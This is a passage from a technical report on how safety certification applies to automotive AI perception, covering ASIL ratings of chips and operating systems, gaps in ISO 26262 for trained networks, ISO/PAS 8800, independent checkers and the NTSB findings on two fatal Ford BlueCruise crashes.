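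A new US rule for emergency braking comes closer to measuring performance, because it sets requirements for the car's actual behaviour. According to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and must brake automatically for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). A track test still gives only a rough bound on reliability. Ten successful runs out of ten are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a system that fails one run in four. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. For results in traffic, Mobileye's 2024 announcement cites research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety on automatic emergency braking in general, rather than on EyeQ. The research found that the technology halves front-to-rear crashes and that the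 pedestrian version cuts crashes by 27 per cent.

TÜV SÜD has also examined a Mobileye vehicle. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that an earlier TÜV SÜD assessment was the basis for Mobileye's permit to test automated cars on open roads in Germany. The requirements for a test permit are much less strict than those for approval for sale.

### Elektrobit's Linux in Mobileye Drive

NVIDIA sells its chip with its own operating system, whereas Mobileye chose Elektrobit's EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications for Mobileye Drive. Elektrobit, a German software company owned by the car supplier AUMOVIO, announced this in February 2026 (Elektrobit, 2026). TÜV Nord had already given this version of Linux a "positive technical assessment" as a safety element out of context, at ASIL B under ISO 26262 and at SIL 2, the second of four levels, under the general industrial standard IEC 61508.

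Elektrobit carefully describes the product as "assessed to be compliant", but Just Auto's *Elektrobit and Mobileye collaborate on safety Linux for Level 4 autonomy* calls it a "safety-certified Linux operating system". A positive assessment may be nearly as good as certification, but a buyer would want to see the report and check which release TÜV Nord assessed, especially since Elektrobit also promises updates in the field.

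ASIL B is also a fairly low rating for a driverless car. Nobody on board can prevent harm after a failure, so controllability will often be rated C3, and a life-threatening hazard in everyday traffic then rates ASIL D. With an ASIL B operating system, other parts of the design would have to help meet that rating. Elektrobit does not say in its announcement which functions of Mobileye Drive will run on its Linux.

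Mobileye Drive combines an operating system that TÜV Nord assessed for an assumed use, chips whose grade Mobileye has not published, perception software that Mobileye wrote and an organisation that TÜV SÜD reviewed. The integrator has to check that the assumptions behind each assessment hold in the combined system. For example, if the Linux assessment assumes that the processor reports every memory error within ten milliseconds, the integrator must confirm that EyeQ6 High does so. Separate assessments can all miss a problem in how two parts work together, because each assessor relies on assumptions about the other part without checking them.

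### Ambarella and Arm

Ambarella, a US company that makes vision processors for cars, says in *Functional safety for automotive vision processors* that its hardware and software both follow an "ASIL-B compliant process", and that an additional core on the chip can act as a "safety island" for ASIL D. A safety island is a small, well-protected part of the chip that supervises the rest. It does a similar job to the external microcontroller in Shashua's example and saves the car maker a component, but a power or temperature fault is more likely to disable both the island and the rest of the chip because they share the same silicon. Like Mobileye's grade for EyeQ6 Lite, these are the supplier's own statements about its process and design.

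Ambarella is more specific about what happens after a fault. It says that its chip makes all errors available to the system within the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the moment it could cause a hazard. The chip has to report an error early enough for the car maker's software to react before that interval ends. Ambarella leaves that reaction to the customer, so timely reporting helps little if the software responds too slowly.

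Arm sells designs that other companies build into their chips. One of them, the Mali-C78AE, processes raw images from up to four cameras in real time, for both human viewing and machine vision. eeNews Europe's *Safety critical automotive image signal processor targets driverless cars* reports that its safety features allow it to meet ASIL B for diagnostics and ASIL D for the avoidance of systematic faults, the same split that TÜV SÜD found in NVIDIA's Orin. Its diagnostics are valuable because if a hardware fault corrupts an image before it reaches the neural network, the network may miss a pedestrian it would otherwise have found. Arm says the design enables system designers to meet ASIL B, so a chip maker that licenses it still has to show that the finished SoC meets that level.

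## What the certificates leave open about the trained model

A pedestrian detector can give a wrong answer on a certified platform without any part malfunctioning. Suppose a man crosses a street at dusk carrying a large cardboard box that hides his head and chest. The camera takes a dim but usable picture. Checksums confirm that no bit changed on the way to the chip, error-correcting codes find no damage to the network's weights in memory, and the lockstep cores produce matching results. The inference software runs the trained network correctly and on time, but the network gives the man a score of 0.22 for "pedestrian". The braking software ignores scores below 0.5, so the car does not slow down.

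Each of these checks compares two things inside the car, such as the image the camera sent and the image the chip received, and none compares the network's answer with what is actually on the street. NVIDIA's certified TensorRT runtime would accurately reproduce the low score, and so would a chip with a higher ASIL capability.

### Misses per hour and faults per hour

Suppose the car encounters 10 pedestrians an hour and its network misses one in 100,000 of them. Both numbers are invented. The rate of misses is then:

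$$10 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 10^{-4}\ \text{per hour}$$

The ASIL D target for random hardware failures is 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 10,000 times lower than the rate at which the networks would miss pedestrians. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day, the networks would miss 100 pedestrians a day, while hardware that just met the target would fail dangerously about once in 100 days.

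The hardware target counts physical faults that violate a safety goal, whereas the miss rate counts wrong answers from working equipment, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the network is 10,000 times too unreliable. Most misses do no harm, because the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the driver brakes, or the network finds the person a few frames later. A developer would have to estimate how often each of these happens to calculate a collision rate from the miss rate.

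The two rates also change independently. If the developer retrains the network to miss one pedestrian in a million, the miss rate falls to 10⁻⁵ per hour and the hardware rate does not change. If the chip maker eliminated every hardware fault, the original fleet would still miss 100 people a day.

### Why the software methods fit a network badly

The failure to detect the man looks like a systematic fault, since the same image will produce the same miss in every car with the same weights. Engineers normally find systematic faults by comparing software with its specification, but nobody has a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines what this means for Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. The difficulty it describes remains, but its counts are out of date because it appeared four months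 before the current edition of the standard.

They summarise the standard's approach to software as the principle that the remaining risk will be acceptable if developers work with enough rigour. Part 6 listed 83 methods for achieving that rigour, from coding guidelines to tests of the finished system. Many of these methods rely on a complete description of what the software should do.

Rules can supply only part of that description for a category like "pedestrian", and people also need examples. Developers therefore train a network instead of programming rules, but Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is no substitute for a specification. A rule such as "brake if a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away" covers an unlimited number of cases, while a training set contains only the cases that someone collected, and often few dangerous ones. The network may also learn incidental details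 of the training images, and the streets may change after training, for example when electric scooters become popular.

The other obstacle is that people can't read a neural network's weights the way they read code. A reviewer can object to a line of code such as "if speed > 80, ignore stationary objects", but in a network the same behaviour could be spread over millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier even without a specification, provided the logic is legible, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

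To estimate the damage, they calculated the share of the standard's methods that would still apply at each ASIL:

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

Here *R* is 2 if the standard highly recommends method *m* at ASIL *a* and 1 if it only recommends the method. *C* is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't. The result is then averaged over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
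|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable model | 26% | 97% |

A typical pedestrian-detection network has neither a full specification nor readable weights. A method must work without either, so at most 26 per cent of verification methods and 52 per cent of testing methods could still apply.

Some methods can still be applied to a trained model but are no longer useful. Code coverage, for instance, measures how much of a program the tests have run. In ordinary braking software, it can reveal that no test has reached the branch for wet roads. A typical image network does the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so one photograph of an empty car park can produce nearly full coverage, even if no test includes a pedestrian.

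Salay and Czarnecki proposed partial specifications, which could include requirements such as "a detection must not disappear when the image gets slightly darker". A developer can test that without defining a pedestrian, although a network could pass the test and still miss the man with the box.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with the network directly. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover a system that works as built but performs too poorly. One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, the subject that Salay and Czarnecki had taken up six years earlier.

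Developers who follow it first define the range of inputs the model must handle, then set metrics and thresholds for its errors. For the man with the box, they might require the model to detect partly hidden pedestrians in poor light and set a maximum miss rate. The dataset has its own life cycle, which includes a safety analysis, requirements, verification and maintenance. In the safety analysis, developers might find that hardly anyone in the training images carries anything larger than a rucksack.

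Evaluation covers the model by itself and the system around it, with guidance on virtual and physical tests. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer collects field data and, if necessary, retrains, revalidates and reapproves the model. An assurance argument connects this evidence to the claim that the AI system is safe enough for its particular use.

The specification has no equivalent of the 99 per cent fault metric for ASIL D. ISO explains that AI's uses are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low residual risk. Conformity therefore does not imply any particular miss rate. An assessor must judge the quality of the argument, which leaves more room for disagreement than checking a ratio against a table.

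At least three companies had obtained ISO/PAS 8800 certificates by late 2026, but none for a trained model. According to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), the Chinese company Geely was the first car maker to obtain one, for its AI safety process. The certifier, SGS-TÜV Saar, had also provided experts to help draft the specification.

In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its own first certificate, for the management processes of a development centre at Dongfeng, a state-owned Chinese car group. TÜV Rheinland rightly argues that assessing software alone is not enough for AI, because datasets, models and training can also affect safety. But its certificate covers only Dongfeng's procedures for dealing with them. Mobileye's ISO 21448 certificate, which Gasgoo reported in October, also covers only a development process.

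The third company, Synopsys, licenses chip designs and says it holds the first *product* certificate, for a hardware block that protects data on the car's internal Ethernet network from tampering. Suriyanarayanan (2026), in *World First*, writes for Synopsys that the specification focuses on "verified product behavior, not just development processes". The behaviour verified here is that of a communication link. The block would help ensure that the neural network receives the camera's real image, but the neural network that missed the man had received the real image.

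王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, reports that Chinese and US experts are jointly leading work on an international standard with quantitative indicators for AI in cars, which is meant to supply some of the missing numbers. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cites a ceiling of one failure per 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) for autonomous driving, which developers would then divide among AI subsystems and driving scenarios. If every miss counted as a failure, the invented pedestrian network would reach this ceiling by itself. The project is at an early stage, so the figure may change.

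The next edition of ISO 26262 seems unlikely to cover a trained model's failure to detect a person, because the draft of its Part 8 still excludes "nominal performance". If that wording survives, such failures will remain under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

### Leaving the network uncertified and adding a checker

Suppliers can reasonably reply that the network doesn't need to be certified. A car maker can assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and add an independent checker, developed to a high ASIL, that blocks dangerous commands. ISO 26262 permits a decomposition in which the checker meets the full ASIL D requirements and the network needs only ordinary quality management. The rule-based guardrails in NVIDIA's Halos OS use a similar approach.

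The attraction is that a checker can have a proper specification. One possible rule is that the car must always be able to stop within the clear road ahead. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration, the car needs a distance of:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is about 16 metres. The rule takes a few lines of code, which engineers can review and test by the methods in Part 6. It applies equally to a person, a box and a fallen tree, so engineers don't have to define what counts as a pedestrian.

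The argument works best when the checker needs information only about the car. For example, to limit how sharply the car may turn at a given speed, the checker needs the speed and the steering angle, which simple sensors measure well. Such a limit can prevent a violent swerve on a motorway, whatever went wrong inside the network.

The stopping rule also needs a measurement of the clear road. If the checker takes that distance from the network's own list of objects and the network has missed the man, it will calculate that the road is clear where he is standing, so the checker needs its own perception. A second trained network would need assurance as well, and ISO/PAS 8800 expressly covers AI used as a safety mechanism. Radar or lidar with conventional processing avoids that problem but gives the checker a cruder picture.

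A checker with its own perception can still miss the same people as the network, which also limits Mobileye's "quadratic" gain. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 100,000, and the checker misses only one in 1,000 overall but one in five of those the network misses, because they are hard for both to detect. Both then miss the same pedestrian once in 500,000 encounters, instead of once in 100 million if their misses were unrelated. The developer has to measure the checker on the pedestrians the network misses, and those cases are rare and hard to collect.

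A more cautious checker is more likely to make the car brake hard without cause, a hazard that Becker and colleagues rated as high as failing to brake. Suppose a radar reports 1,000 stationary objects an hour, including signs, bridges and drain covers, and the checker misclassifies one in 10,000 of them as an obstacle. The car then makes a needless emergency stop every ten hours. The developer can raise the confidence required before the car brakes, but some necessary stops will then come too late or not at all.

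Jain (2026), in *Harmonizing Generative AI and ISO 26262 for Safe and Intelligent ADAS Systems*, found a similar trade-off in a simulation of AI-based radar perception. In difficult conditions, the AI detected a larger share of the real objects but also raised somewhat more false alarms. Jain discusses "deterministic supervision" and confidence thresholds as ways to contain such a system, though a threshold only shifts the balance between missed objects and false alarms.

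A checker can still be useful even if it misses a fifth of the network's failures, because it catches the rest. Its high ASIL is evidence that it applies its rule reliably to whatever distance the sensors supply, but that distance may be wrong.

### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Two fatal crashes in the United States involved this kind of trade-off. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was running BlueCruise, a level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on approved highways. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

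On the night of 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai at 72 mph (116 km/h) in a work zone with a 45 mph limit and pushed it into a stopped Toyota. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The NTSB found no record of braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system before either crash.

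The Philadelphia car recorded more data. Its camera system detected no threat. The software that combines camera and radar data detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, most likely from the radar alone, but with too little confidence to request emergency braking. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but can produce false detections from bridges and other fixed structures. Full braking for those 0.4 seconds would have reduced the speed by less than 9 mph.

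Ford had deliberately limited another function, adaptive cruise control, so that above 65 mph it does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it feared the system would mistake signs or overpasses for stopped vehicles and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. Emergency braking had no such cut-off, but Ford said it did not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stopped vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these.

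The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond. It concluded that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. It said a contributing factor in San Antonio was the inability of the car's automation, including emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were speeding and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that both situations were probably beyond what the collision avoidance systems could handle.

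NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, had already identified the same weakness. Its notice *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) upgraded an investigation of about 129,000 Mach-Es and said that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions. NHTSA puts the cruise-control cut-off at 62 mph, slightly below the NTSB's figure. It also found a pattern of complaints from Ford owners that cruise control had failed to respond to stopped or slow traffic.

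The camera technology may have come from Mobileye. Ford (2020) announced that Mobileye's EyeQ chips and vision software would support emergency braking across its new models and hands-free driving in the Mach-E. This was a plan for the model, so it does not confirm what the two cars contained. The NTSB mentions no hardware fault in its statements of probable cause, so there is also no basis for blaming a chip. The data it describes do not establish whether the weak point was a trained network, the radar or the confidence threshold. If everything ran as designed, a chip with a higher ASIL capability would have calculated the same low confidence.

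Tests of the whole car can expose such limits, but only at the speeds they include. The Mach-E did well in consumer tests of emergency braking, none of which approached a stopped vehicle at more than about 50 mph. The new US braking rule, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires emergency braking to activate at up to 90 mph but does not specify how much speed the car must lose above 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet (45 metres) away, the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph. In the crash data the NTSB cites, slowing from 74 to 39 mph before impact cuts the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.
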